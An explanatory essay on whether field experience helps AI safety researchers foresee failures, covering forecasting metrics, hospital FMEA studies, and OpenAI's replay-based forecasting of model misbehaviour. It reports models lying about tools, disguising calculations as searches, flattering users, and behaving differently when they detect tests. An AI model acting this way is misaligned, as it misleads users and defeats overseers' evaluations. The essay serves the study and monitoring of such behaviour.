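# Does Deployment Experience Help AI Safety Researchers Anticipate Failures?

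## The question and what would count as an answer

AI safety researchers study how AI systems could cause harm and how to prevent it. Much of this work happens before a system reaches the public, when researchers train models, question them, and test them on prepared tasks. After deployment, when the system is released to people who use it for their own purposes, it receives requests that no tester wrote. Some safety researchers spend part of their careers close to deployment, where they help customers, deliberately attack systems to find faults, or respond to failures as they happen. Many people assume that this experience teaches researchers to foresee what will go wrong next.

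Deployment experience plausibly helps AI safety researchers anticipate failures, but no published study appears to have tested this. A test would need a clear definition of anticipation, which here means naming a failure mode before it appears in use, ideally with an estimate of how likely it is. A failure mode is a distinct way a system can go wrong. If a coding agent deletes one customer's database and later deletes another's, those are two incidents of the same failure mode.

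### What the people do

Safety researchers already differ in how close their work is to users. OpenAI's *Researcher, Pretraining Safety*, a job advertisement, describes a team that studies how and when unsafe behaviour emerges during training, long before customers use the model. OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* describes a second team, in the same department, that turns real-world failures into training signals for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves).

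MATS Research, which prepares people for careers in AI safety, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that the companies building the most capable models also treat safety research and production implementation as distinct roles. Researchers try out ideas, and implementers fit them into a product, where reducing harmful output must not make the model less accurate or worse at coding. So a safety researcher can work for years at a company with a vast number of users and seldom see how its models affect them.

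A deployment-facing role puts a person in contact with a system that people use or are about to use. The main kinds of role expose people to rather different things.

Customer work shows how people behave when nobody has told them what to do. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes that real users often interact with a system in ways its developers did not assume. Businesses that build on someone else's model add their own data and tools, and they may add safeguards or leave them out. *The Factory Gate Fallacy*, a forum post, lists the safety skills these businesses need, including monitoring, hazard analysis and managing the change when a model is updated. Customer work misses failures that nobody complains about, such as a wrong answer that the user believes. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026), a perspective piece without new data, argues that many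 of the most consequential failures in deployed systems look like normal operation.

A red team is a group that attacks or stresses a system on purpose. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did this work on generative AI or worked close to it, including in-house testers, contractors, engineers and product managers. More than half had been doing it for less than a year. The interviewees described subtle risks to vulnerable users that stayed invisible until after release. Red teaming teaches a person much more about what a determined attacker can get out of a system than about how often ordinary use goes wrong.

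Incident response is the work of detecting, containing and explaining a failure that is under way. Anthropic's security responders build detection tools, take turns on call and handle everything from outside attacks to insider threats, most of which target the company. The investigators described in Anthropic's *Technical Threat Investigator, Safeguards* look for people who abuse its products. Either job lets a person trace a failure from cause to consequence and see which safeguard failed. But the sample is skewed, because responders see only the failures that somebody noticed and thought serious enough to escalate.

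A study that found a benefit from one of these jobs would not establish it for the others.

### Four claims in one

People who say that field experience improves foresight may mean any of several things:

- Researchers with field experience name more of the failures that later occur.
- They name them earlier.
- They judge better how likely each failure is.
- They get more failures fixed.

Deployment experience may help a researcher in one way and not in others. A support engineer who has handled a hundred cases of the same fault may know how often it occurs but have no idea what the next product will do. A researcher back from a red team may identify the same failures as everyone else, but three months sooner. A researcher may also get more problems fixed after a rotation (a temporary move to another team, followed by a return) because they know whom to call. That would be a good reason to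 rotate people, but not evidence of better foresight.

### From use to repair

For field experience to make deployed systems safer through better anticipation, four links must hold.

**Real use contains information that the laboratory lacks.** This is the best-supported link. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that testing before release cannot anticipate all failure modes because the possible uses are too varied. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found that replaying past conversations through a new model helped to identify categories of failure that nobody had been tracking. That result may also weaken the case for field work, since the information came from records and researchers did not need to do field work to get it.

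**People learn from deployment experience.** Someone who sees many failures but never finds out what caused them may remember them vividly but learn little from them.

**People carry what they learn back to research.** Some of what people learn from deployment is tacit knowledge, which they use but cannot fully write down, so it may reach research only when they move there themselves. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) reports a large gap in knowledge transfer from AI safety research to the developers who build on AI models, but whether lessons pass more easily from practice to research is a separate question.

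**The organisation acts on the warning.** Someone can foresee a problem and be overruled or ignored. In 2025, testers at OpenAI voiced unease about a model update, which the company released and soon withdrew. Ren and colleagues found that organisational resistance and inertia weakened red teaming even where the testers were competent.

Losses at each link compound. If 70% of useful lessons survived each link, and the links were independent, only about 24% would survive all four (0.7⁴). The 70% figure is made up, but the example shows how a practice can look sensible at every step and still achieve little overall. A researcher's own foresight could improve with only the information and learning links in place, but users benefit only if the organisation also acts.

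### Measuring foresight

Four measures correspond roughly to the claims about foresight:

- *Recall* is the share of the failures that later occurred which someone had named beforehand.
- *Precision* is the share of the failures someone named which later occurred.
- *Lead time* is the interval between naming a failure and its first appearance in use.
- *Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and outcomes. Of all the failures to which a well-calibrated researcher gives a 20% chance, about one in five occurs.

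An invented example shows why the choice matters. Suppose 25 distinct failures occur in the year after a release. Before the release, a group of researchers who had rotated through deployment-facing roles listed 50 possible failures, of which 10 occurred. A group who had stayed in the laboratory listed 15, of which 6 occurred.

| | Listed | Came true | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated researchers | 50 | 10 | 10/25 = 40% | 10/50 = 20% |
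| Other researchers | 15 | 6 | 6/25 = 24% | 6/15 = 40% |

The rotated group caught more of the failures that occurred but raised far more false alarms. Which group did better depends on how much catching a failure is worth relative to the effort of investigating an entry. The rotated group's list has 35 more entries and 4 more hits. If every entry takes the same effort to investigate and every hit is worth the same, the longer list is better only when catching a failure is worth more than 35/4, or about nine, investigations. Catching a failure that could kill someone is easily worth that much, but catching a formatting bug is not.

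The rotated group's higher recall in this example may also be an artefact of its longer list, since anyone can raise recall by writing down more things. In a fairer comparison, both groups would rank their entries and only the top 15 from each would be scored. If the rotated group's 10 hits were spread evenly through its list, its top 15 would contain about 3, half as many as the other group's. If the hits were concentrated at the top, the rotated group could score higher on both measures.

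Hospitals have produced real figures of this kind through failure mode and effects analysis, a procedure in which staff map a process and list how each step could go wrong. Kornek, Lotter and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops*, started with 23 failure modes that staff at a German clinic had already listed, then collected incident reports for 15 months. Staff reported 11 of the 23 during that time, and the clinic deduced another 16 failure modes from reports that fitted nothing on the list. That gives a precision of 48% (11 of the 23 listed) and a recall of 41% (11 of the 27 identified from reports).

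Recall rises to 68% if one counts reports instead of failure modes, because 91 of the 133 relevant reports matched a mode on the list. A single mode, an organ missing or wrongly marked on the treatment plan, accounted for 68 reports. So the same list looks mediocre or fairly good depending on which unit is counted. Both figures are somewhat uncertain, because the reporting screen offered the listed modes as buttons, which may have steered people towards them, and because the clinic's 16 additions include some that could have contributed to an event but were not shown to have done so. The clinic gave the added modes about the same risk priority as the original ones, so the misses were not trivial.

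Two British studies found similar coverage when they counted incidents. Gilmore and Rowbottom (2021), in *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, matched 25 of 38 reported incidents in lung radiotherapy to a list of 36 failure modes. Nine of the 13 unmatched incidents were delays or scheduling problems. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, compared two hospital teams' lists for a pair of antibiotics with the incident database and matched 13 of 22 incidents. These incidents had happened before the teams met, so the comparison tests whether practitioners can list known kinds of failure, not whether they can predict new ones. Seven of the nine misses were omitted doses, which is striking because the teams worked with these drugs and omitted doses were the most commonly reported failure.

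Good calibration is harder to find. Shebl's teams scored one failure as likely to happen every three or four days, but the staff who reported the matching incident rated it rare. Under-reporting could explain some of that gap. There is also little reason to expect good calibration on familiar problems to carry over to unfamiliar ones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes this point about AI forecasters, who may do well on short, well-specified questions and badly on long-range, vague ones. It adds that AI researchers' expertise in their subject is not expertise in forecasting.

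All these measures rest on some decisions that look clerical and are not.

Checking a forecast requires judging whether each prediction matches an event. In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014), two researchers independently compared two lists of risks for the same blood-thinning clinic. Their agreement on which entries matched had a kappa of 0.48, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They had to add a category for partial matches and talk through the remaining disagreements. An entry such as "the model gives bad advice" would match almost any event, so forecasters can appear accurate by being vague.

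Another question is where one failure mode ends and the next begins. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers several rules for deciding when a failure counts as new. A failure may count as new if it falls outside the categories already seen, if it differs enough from earlier failures by some measure of similarity, or if existing fixes would not address it. The rule about fixes seems the most useful here because it ties the count to what a developer would have to do.

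Measuring recall also requires a complete list of the failures that occurred, which nobody has. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which classifies 1,331 publicly reported AI incidents involving children, notes that its frequencies describe the reports, not the underlying population of interactions. AI companies have better records, including usage logs and safety incident reports, but outside researchers mostly cannot see them, as *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) points out.

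Precision is also a flawed measure, because if a researcher predicts a failure and an engineer then prevents it, the warning counts as a false alarm. Forecasters will therefore score lower on precision in organisations that are better at acting on warnings.

### Who goes into the field

Even if a study found that safety researchers with a year in incident response had better recall than their colleagues, this would not show that the year had helped. The difference could be a selection effect, meaning that it comes from who joined the group and not from what they did there. People who volunteer for incident response may already be more curious about failure or more suspicious by temperament.

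Hiring criteria add a further selection effect. OpenAI's job posting *Researcher, Robustness and Safety Training* lists experience of safety work for model deployment among the marks of a suitable candidate, along with four or more years in AI safety and a degree in computer science, machine learning or a related field. A comparison within such a team would mix the effect of deployment work with the effects of everything else that got people hired. In Shebl's hospital study, 14 of the 70 professionals invited to the meetings took part, which gives a sense of how strong self-selection can be.

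A simple comparison could also understate the benefit, because a manager asked to lend someone to customer support may send the person the research team will miss least.

Testing the same people before and after a rotation removes some of this, but six months later they also have more general experience and are making predictions about a different model.

### The nearest existing evidence

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a direct comparison in AI. It compares the risks that developers described in the documentation of models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, with risks from the research literature and incidents from a public database built on news reports. Malicious use made up 22% of the incidents, 17% of the researchers' risks and 4% of the developers'. Misinformation made up 13%, 6% and 10%, respectively. Compared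 with the incidents, researchers gave more attention to social and environmental harms (18% against 4%), and developers gave more attention to bias and the technical limits of models.

This comparison does not show that people closer to the product are worse at anticipating failures, even for malicious use. Developers who publish a model may never meet its users, so they do not stand in for people with field experience. The share of a list devoted to a type of risk also doesn't measure how many later incidents the list anticipated. If a researcher named every type of fraud that later occurred, along with a thousand other risks, fraud would make up a tiny share of the list even though the researcher had anticipated all of it. Rao and colleagues also did not separate incidents that happened after a risk was written down from those that happened before.

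Other studies are related to the question but do not answer it. *The Perils of Agency* (2026) draws on interviews with 35 IBM developers about how they notice and handle the risks of AI agents, but all 35 had built agents for users, so the study cannot compare them with developers who had not. Ren and colleagues interviewed people in and around red teaming but did not score anyone's predictions.

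### A trial that would settle it

A randomised trial could separate the effect of deployment work from the effect of who chooses it. One or more companies would recruit safety researchers willing to rotate and randomly assign them to three groups. The first would spend, say, six months in a deployment-facing role. The second would continue doing research and rotate later, so that its members didn't lose the opportunity. The third would study incident records instead of rotating, perhaps with one of the tools reviewed in *RiskLens* (2026), which retrieve or summarise past failures for people designing new products. Comparing the first and third groups would help show whether researchers benefit from deployment work itself or could gain as much by reading incident reports.

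Before the next release, every participant would get the same information about the new system and, working alone, write a ranked list of specific failures they expect, with a probability for each. An independent team would date and store the lists. Over the following year, judges who did not know which group an entry came from would match entries to the failures that occurred, using rules fixed in advance. The analysis would compare the groups' recall at equal list length, then their precision, lead time and calibration. The company would have to track repairs separately to learn whether rotation also leads to fixes.

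The first obstacle is the number of researchers a trial would need. Suppose individual recall scores had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and rotation raised the average from 24% to 40%, as in the invented example. A comparison of two groups would need about 25 researchers in each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. If rotation added only 8 points, it would need about 98 in each. MATS Research found that the field's main bottleneck is experienced researchers who can supervise others, so sending dozens of them to answer customers for half a year would take away people the field is already short of. The trial would also have to cover several releases, since even a large group's predictions about one release are evidence about that release only. During that time the models, and perhaps the jobs, would keep changing.

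A researcher back from incident response will also tell colleagues in the comparison group about it, which shrinks the difference between the groups and makes an effect harder to detect. Randomising whole teams would reduce this leakage but require even more people.

The hardest problem may be ethical. The cleanest test would keep the lists sealed until the year was over, because a warning that leads to a fix may prevent the failure it predicted, and the prediction then can't be scored fairly. But no responsible company could keep a credible prediction of serious harm sealed. The independent team would have to pass dangerous entries on at once, and the judges could then check whether the predicted failure appears in a copy of the system without the fix. This check would work only for failures that a tester can reproduce. Failures that depend on how real people behave over weeks or months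 would be much harder to score, and these are the ones that field experience is supposed to help researchers see.

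## What real use reveals, and whether its records can replace experience

Safety researchers can learn from deployment only if it reveals things their laboratories don't already know. What laboratories publish is one sign of what they know. Strauss and colleagues gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025, with authors at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. They used a language model to help identify 1,178 of these as research on safety or reliability. They also searched titles and abstracts for keywords from eight areas where deployed systems can do serious harm or expose their makers to legal action, including medicine, finance, misinformation and copyright. After splitting the credit for joint papers, they counted 67 matching papers from the companies and 217 from the universities,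 or 4% and 6% of each group's output. Only six of the companies' papers matched the keywords for effects on behaviour, such as persuasion, addictive design and sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter users or agree too readily).

The 4% is a share of all the companies' generative AI papers, including those on making models more capable, so it does not mean that 96% of their safety research ignores deployment. The keywords also identify a paper's topic rather than its evidence, so a laboratory test of sycophancy counts as a match, while a study of usage logs that doesn't use the listed words does not. Strauss and colleagues also produced a more relevant estimate by having two language models sort the papers on testing and evaluation. Only about 15–35% dealt substantively with what happens after deployment, although both models left many papers unclassified.

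Neither figure covers what companies learn but don't publish. The sample leaves out system cards, the safety reports companies publish with new models, and some companies may be withholding research for competitive reasons. So public research on deployed systems looks scarce, which gives outside researchers a good reason to want access to the field. For a researcher inside a company, the value of going into the field depends on what the company's records already contain.

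### What incident reports contain

Anyone can read public reports of AI failures. Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RealHarm*, reviewed more than 700 incidents from the AI Incident Database (a public collection built largely on news reports), social media and news sites, looking for failures of chatbots and similar systems that had harmed the organisation deploying them. Only 68 cases included enough of the original conversation to study. Misinformation was the most common problem, at more than a third of incidents. Model flaws caused 76% of incidents and deliberate abuse 15%, although AI safety researchers put a lot of effort into attacks.

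Le Jeune and colleagues then ran the 68 conversations through ten moderation systems, the filters that companies use to block harmful exchanges. OpenAI's filter flagged 8 of them. The most sensitive dedicated filter flagged 52, but with a false-alarm rate of 40%. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, flagged 61 when given a list of hazards that the team had drawn up from the incidents. The comparison is partly circular, since the list came from the same cases, and GPT-4o is more capable than most filters. It still suggests that a short written summary of past failures can convey much of what real use reveals, even without direct experience.

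Such collections are skewed by how cases get into them. Le Jeune and colleagues found their incidents through the news and social media, so it is not surprising that reputational damage was the main harm in 87% of them. The researchers acknowledge this bias and warn against treating their collection as a quantitative benchmark.

The same problem complicates a more striking result from *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*. Researchers interviewed 16 people who build software on existing AI models and surveyed another 86 about how important it was to address each concern raised in the interviews. They also sorted 874 entries from the AI Incident Database by those concerns, and an incident could fall under several.

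| Concern | Average importance (out of 5) | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Content of fine-tuning data (used to adapt a model) | 4.56 | 7.6% |
| Leaks of private data | 4.55 | 2.1% |
| Content of pre-training data (used to build the model) | 4.52 | 0.5% |
| Storage and handling of data | 4.35 | 3.1% |
| Malicious use | 4.35 | 27.7% |
| Unreliable output | 4.27 | 50.3% |
| Harmful or biased output | 4.24 | 32.4% |
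| Irresponsible or unintended use | 4.21 | 30.9% |

Survey respondents rated none of the four concerns that appeared in more than a quarter of incidents as more important than any of the four that rarely appeared. This is weak evidence that developers worry about the wrong things, because the scores are close together and 81% of respondents rated even the lowest-scoring concern very or extremely important. Users also seldom see faults in training data, so these faults rarely reach a database of public reports. Computer vision was involved in 43% of the incidents, including self-driving cars that ran red lights, but in only 15% of the respondents' projects.

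Incident reports are therefore a decent source of *kinds* of failure and a poor source of rates.

### Forecasting from old conversations

Usage logs fix much of this because they include unreported failures and exchanges in which nothing went wrong, as well as the reported failures. A company that keeps its users' conversations can therefore calculate how often each failure occurs. If it can also use the logs to predict how the next model will fail, a researcher may have little need to spend six months near customers.

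OpenAI's replay method, Deployment Simulation, does this. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* sets out the steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations between users and the current model. Cut each one off just after a message from the user, which removes the old model's reply and everything that followed.
2. Have the candidate model, which nobody outside the company has used yet, write a new reply.
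3. Run an automated audit of the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed.
4. Have another model grade each reply against a fixed description of every known misbehaviour. The share of replies that fail is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Suppose a user asked the old model to look up a train time. The method discards the old model's answer and gives the same question to the new model. If the new model invents a search result, the grader counts one case of lying about tools.

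The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, with identifying details removed. They tracked 20 behaviours, 11 of which involved content that OpenAI's rules forbid or restrict, such as hateful material or replies that feed a user's delusions. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. They registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 Thinking in advance and reconstructed what the method would have predicted for earlier models.

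OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's summary of the work, gives a median error of 1.5 times. If a behaviour occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, a forecast with that error would be either 15 or about 6.7. That is easily accurate enough to tell a common problem from a rare one, but not to detect a modest deterioration, because a rise from 10 to 13 is smaller than the typical error. Half the forecasts were off by more than 1.5 times, and OpenAI says the worst errors can be roughly ten times larger.

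A selection of the GPT-5.4 forecasts shows the range. All rates are cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Actual rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Actual rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

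The rate of lying about tools tripled between models, and the replay did impressively well to predict the new level to within 5%. Someone with years of experience with GPT-5.2's users would have had no obvious way to predict that increase. But the replay missed a similar jump in emotional reliance.

### How much better than the alternatives?

The best-known result covers behaviours whose rate changed by at least 1.5 times. The replay correctly predicted whether they would become more or less common in 92% of cases, against 54% for OpenAI's usual tests, which consist of prompts that made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI says in the GPT-5.6 system card that error rates on such prompts do not represent average traffic.

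The percentages represent only 12 correct predictions for simulated deployment and 7 for the usual tests, out of 13 cases pooled over three releases. A forum summary of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* attributes the 92% to the GPT-5.4 study, but only four of the 13 cases come from that release, and the other nine are reconstructions. Three of the usual tests' six misses concerned extremist content. No model failed any of the test prompts in that category, so the tests could not detect a change in either direction. Across all 27 cases in which both methods made a prediction, including those with small changes, simulated deployment was right 20 times and the usual tests 16 times.

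Surprisingly, the replay was no more accurate overall than the much easier method of assuming that each behaviour would stay as common as it was with the last model. The replay was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours. Frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 for 11 behaviours, and the replay was more accurate for 8 of these. Foresight matters most for behaviours that change this much, but nobody knows beforehand which ones they will be.

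OpenAI registered its first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, it improved the replay software and registered new forecasts on April 20, one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The team therefore made the published forecasts without seeing the results, but not entirely before release. The original forecasts did not beat the usual tests by more than chance could explain (p = 0.13). After the revision and a later correction of errors in the analysis, the replay narrowly beat those tests (p = 0.047), and the paper cautions against treating that as confirmation.

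Replay has another advantage that doesn't depend on these comparisons, because it looks more like real use than laboratory tests do. Models can often tell when someone is testing them, and may behave better as a result. When asked to sort transcripts into tests and real use, GPT-5.2 classed at least 98.9% of ordinary test runs as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. This supports the claim that real use holds information laboratories lack, since a model that suspects a test may not behave as it otherwise would.

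### The calculator that looked like a search

Calculator hacking is the result most relevant to anticipation, because nobody had listed it as a failure mode beforehand. GPT-5.1 began using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. A user who saw a search in progress might have trusted the answer more than it deserved. OpenAI knows of no other significant new form of misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT traffic during the period.

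The researchers ran the audit on a reconstruction of the GPT-5.1 release after the fact, so it did not warn anyone about calculator hacking at the time. The paper and OpenAI's fuller account say the audit would have surfaced the behaviour before release, though OpenAI also says at one point that the method was able to surface it then. Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 was also about as easy a target as one could choose, since it had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the study. The paper describes the finding as limited evidence from one relatively common behaviour, which seems right.

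By the time of GPT-5.4, calculator hacking was on the list and had its own grader. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, compared with 11.0 for the previous model, so a manager reading the forecast could reasonably have thought the problem was fading. But the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

The researchers traced most of this error to the replay software. They had GPT-5.4 answer its own users' past messages, so that any remaining gap had to come from differences between the replay and the real product. Those differences were the main source of the largest errors. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the product, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI has since fixed what it suspects was the main fault, a sampling system that differed from the one serving real users. Experience with the live product might have led an engineer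 to distrust the forecast for a behaviour that depends on the browser tool, though this is speculation.

### Rare failures and new uses

Researchers can't use logs to find behaviours that are too rare to appear in them. OpenAI says its approach cannot be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. Even if a behaviour occurs at exactly that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages has about a 37% chance of containing no examples of it.

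Discovering a new behaviour is harder than counting a known one, because a single odd reply is easy to dismiss. The researchers assumed that their audit would catch any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times. By that rule, auditing about 700,000 real conversations after GPT-5.4's release would reliably find behaviours as rare as about 1 in 35,000, while auditing 200,000 replayed conversations before release would reliably find only those at least as common as about 1 in 10,000. Both limits depend on ten appearances being enough, which one successful detection can't establish.

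Severe failures may be far rarer than that. One that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million, but would happen about a hundred times in a billion. This rarity is a reason to use red teaming, which can set up conditions that ordinary users seldom create. It does not by itself justify relying on field experience, since one person sees far fewer conversations than the replay does.

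Replayed conversations can also miss changes in how people use a new model, because they all took place with an older model and users asked for what seemed worth asking of it. This mattered less than the researchers had expected between successive versions of the same chat product. But they warn that their results don't show the method would still work after a large change in what a model can do. For example, if a company gives its model control of a user's bank account for the first time, no old conversation will include a request for it to move money.

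The logs are also incomplete. OpenAI's study left out business accounts, traffic from developers who build on its models, coding agents, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not let the company use their data to improve models. Strauss and colleagues note a similar gap at Anthropic, whose privacy-preserving tool for analysing conversations, Clio, covered users of the company's own app but not businesses that built on its models. So the records contain the least information about customers who connect models to their own data and tools.

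Agents are harder to test by replay because they act on files, servers and accounts as well as replying. To replay an agent's work faithfully, the company would have to restore all of these to their earlier state. Giving an unreleased agent access to the live versions could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. OpenAI instead has another model simulate the tools. The researchers tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's own employees had used a coding agent. They gave the simulating model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. A separate model then tried to pick the real session from a pair of one real and one simulated. It chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time when the simulating model worked without these aids, and 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing,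 when it had all of them.

That is a real advance, but showing that the sessions look authentic doesn't show that forecasts from them are accurate. A company's employees are also unrepresentative of the people who will eventually use its agents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published in September 2026, continues this work with a section on forecasting misaligned behaviour from the same kind of internal traffic.

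### Can outsiders do this with public data?

Outside researchers without access to private logs have a partial substitute in WildChat, a public set of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to ChatGPT models in return for agreeing to share their chats. OpenAI's researchers replayed about 100,000 of these conversations through newer models and compared the results with the company's private records.

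The old public chats did better than one might expect. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that predictions from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, against 1.75 for recent private data. Predictions from WildChat about which of two models would misbehave more were right 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. WildChat prompts even brought out calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one. Nobody in 2023 had seen that behaviour, but people were already asking the sort of question that triggers it.

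WildChat is a weaker guide to agents. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors were about 37 times larger for the six behaviours most connected with agents, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting finished work. This seems inconsistent with their average error of 3.6 times for all eight misaligned behaviours, which include these six. The two figures probably use different scales, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

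Outsiders also can't read a model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders used to judge dishonesty. In the paper, hiding this reasoning raised the average error of WildChat-based estimates for misaligned behaviours from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, but the difference could be due to chance. Insiders may lose this advantage if future models reason in ways people can't follow.

### What a person could still add

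For ordinary chat, then, a company with good logs already has much of the information that a researcher would go into the field to find, in a form that can be counted. A person could add to this mainly by choosing what to look for, interpreting odd results, and knowing things the logs don't record.

The graders count only the behaviours they are given. OpenAI's list of 20 has no entry for sycophancy as such, although sycophancy led the company to withdraw an update to its GPT-4o model in 2025. The entries on emotional reliance and on reinforcing delusions cover some of its worst forms. The automated audit is supposed to catch what the list omits, but in this study it looked only for new kinds of misaligned behaviour, and an overly agreeable reply can look helpful. A researcher who has dealt with users who received such replies may be quicker to see that sycophancy belongs on the list, but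 a researcher who spent a week reading complaints might see it just as quickly.

Odd results need someone to interpret them. When GPT-5.5 scored poorly on a test for hateful content, OpenAI investigated and found that the model had done nothing wrong. The low score came from requests to translate hateful text, which OpenAI's rules allow. Calculator hacking, in which a model opens a browser to do a sum, also required judgement. It could have been mere inefficiency, and somebody had to decide that presenting the sum as a search was misleading. Both judgements are easier for a person who knows what users want and how they interpret what they see on screen, though neither obviously requires a job in the field.

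The best argument for going where a system is used comes from research on innovation. In *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving* (1994), the economist Eric von Hippel asked why some problems get solved at the factory that makes a product and others where people use it. He defined the stickiness of a piece of information as the cost of moving it to a particular place in a form that a particular person can use. Information can be sticky because it is tacit, like a mechanic's sense that an engine sounds wrong. It can also be sticky if the recipient lacks the background to understand it, or if solving the problem takes a great deal of it and nobody can say beforehand which part will matter.

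By this definition, a chat transcript is easy to transfer, but parts of its meaning are not. It records the question and the reply, but usually not why the person asked, whether they believed the answer, or what they did with it. A hospital clerk may paste a model's summary into a patient's file without reading it because the queue is long. In the log, the clerk looks like a satisfied user. The clerk could explain this in a minute if asked, but a researcher who has never watched the work would not know to ask. Some of this knowledge could therefore be put into words, so it isn't tacit, but it goes unshared because the person who has it and the person who needs it don't know about each other.

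Von Hippel argued that when the information needed to solve a problem is sticky, or hard to transfer, the problem-solving tends to move to where the information is. If two places each have sticky information, the work may go back and forth between them. In AI safety, people at the users' site know how the work there is done, and people in the laboratory know how models behave and how to change them. A rotation is one way for researchers to move between the two.

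The other option is to invest in making the information less sticky, as Deployment Simulation does. OpenAI describes a one-time cost for the infrastructure, after which the company can reuse the conversations and graders for each new model. Each rotation, by contrast, takes months of a scarce researcher's time. But the software can only transfer what somebody recorded. It would miss a customer's plan to let an agent approve refunds next month, which an account manager may hear about in a meeting long before there is a log to replay.

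Von Hippel was writing about product development, and nobody seems to have tested whether his argument holds for safety researchers. It does suggest that a researcher who works on ordinary chat at a company with full logs would probably learn more from a month of reading transcripts than from a month on a support desk. The case for going in person is much stronger with business customers who run agents on their own systems, because OpenAI's study did not include their traffic and some of what matters happens outside the conversation.

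## Whether people with field experience find more faults

Researchers in usability, software security and construction have compared how good people with different amounts and kinds of experience are at finding faults, and their results conflict. Some kinds of experience helped a great deal, but years on the job often made no measurable difference. A person can see failures every day for years and still be no better than a newcomer at finding the next one. Psychologists who study expertise can explain fairly well when to expect each result.

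### When experience produces skill

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) examines when to trust an expert's intuition. Gary Klein had spent much of his career studying experts who decide well under pressure, such as the commanders of firefighting crews, while Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his running experiments in which people's intuitions went wrong. They expected to disagree but found that they mostly agreed.

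"Conditions for Intuitive Expertise", by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, describes skilled intuition as recognition. A detail of the situation reminds the expert of a familiar pattern, which includes the answer. Nurses in one intensive care unit for newborns could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, but at first they couldn't explain how. By asking them about particular cases, researchers compiled a list of signs, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature.

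This kind of skill needs an environment with regular cues, meaning signs that reliably go with what happens next. People also need to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Firefighting and medicine offer fairly regular cues. The stock market doesn't, because a share's price already reflects any public information that would help predict it. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that such expertise emerges only under identifiable conditions.

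Sometimes feedback is worse than useless. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. The physician checked by feeling their tongues, without washing hands in between, and so gave them the disease and became more confident with each success.

Expertise is also narrower than people tend to assume. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail, and auditors may be good with unpaid bills but poor at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein think such uneven expertise is the rule. Experts often can't tell where their skill ends, because wrong intuitions come to mind in the same way as right ones. If a researcher returns from six months with customers certain about how the next agent will fail, that certainty is weak evidence that they are right.

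These conditions apply to quick judgements, but a researcher who lists possible failures before a release has days to think. They can also learn from a single failure by analysing it carefully, without any practice. So the conditions are probably less strict for anticipating failures than for a firefighter's hunch. However, researchers can only analyse the possible failures they think of, and that depends on what they have learned to recognise.

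### What each job can teach

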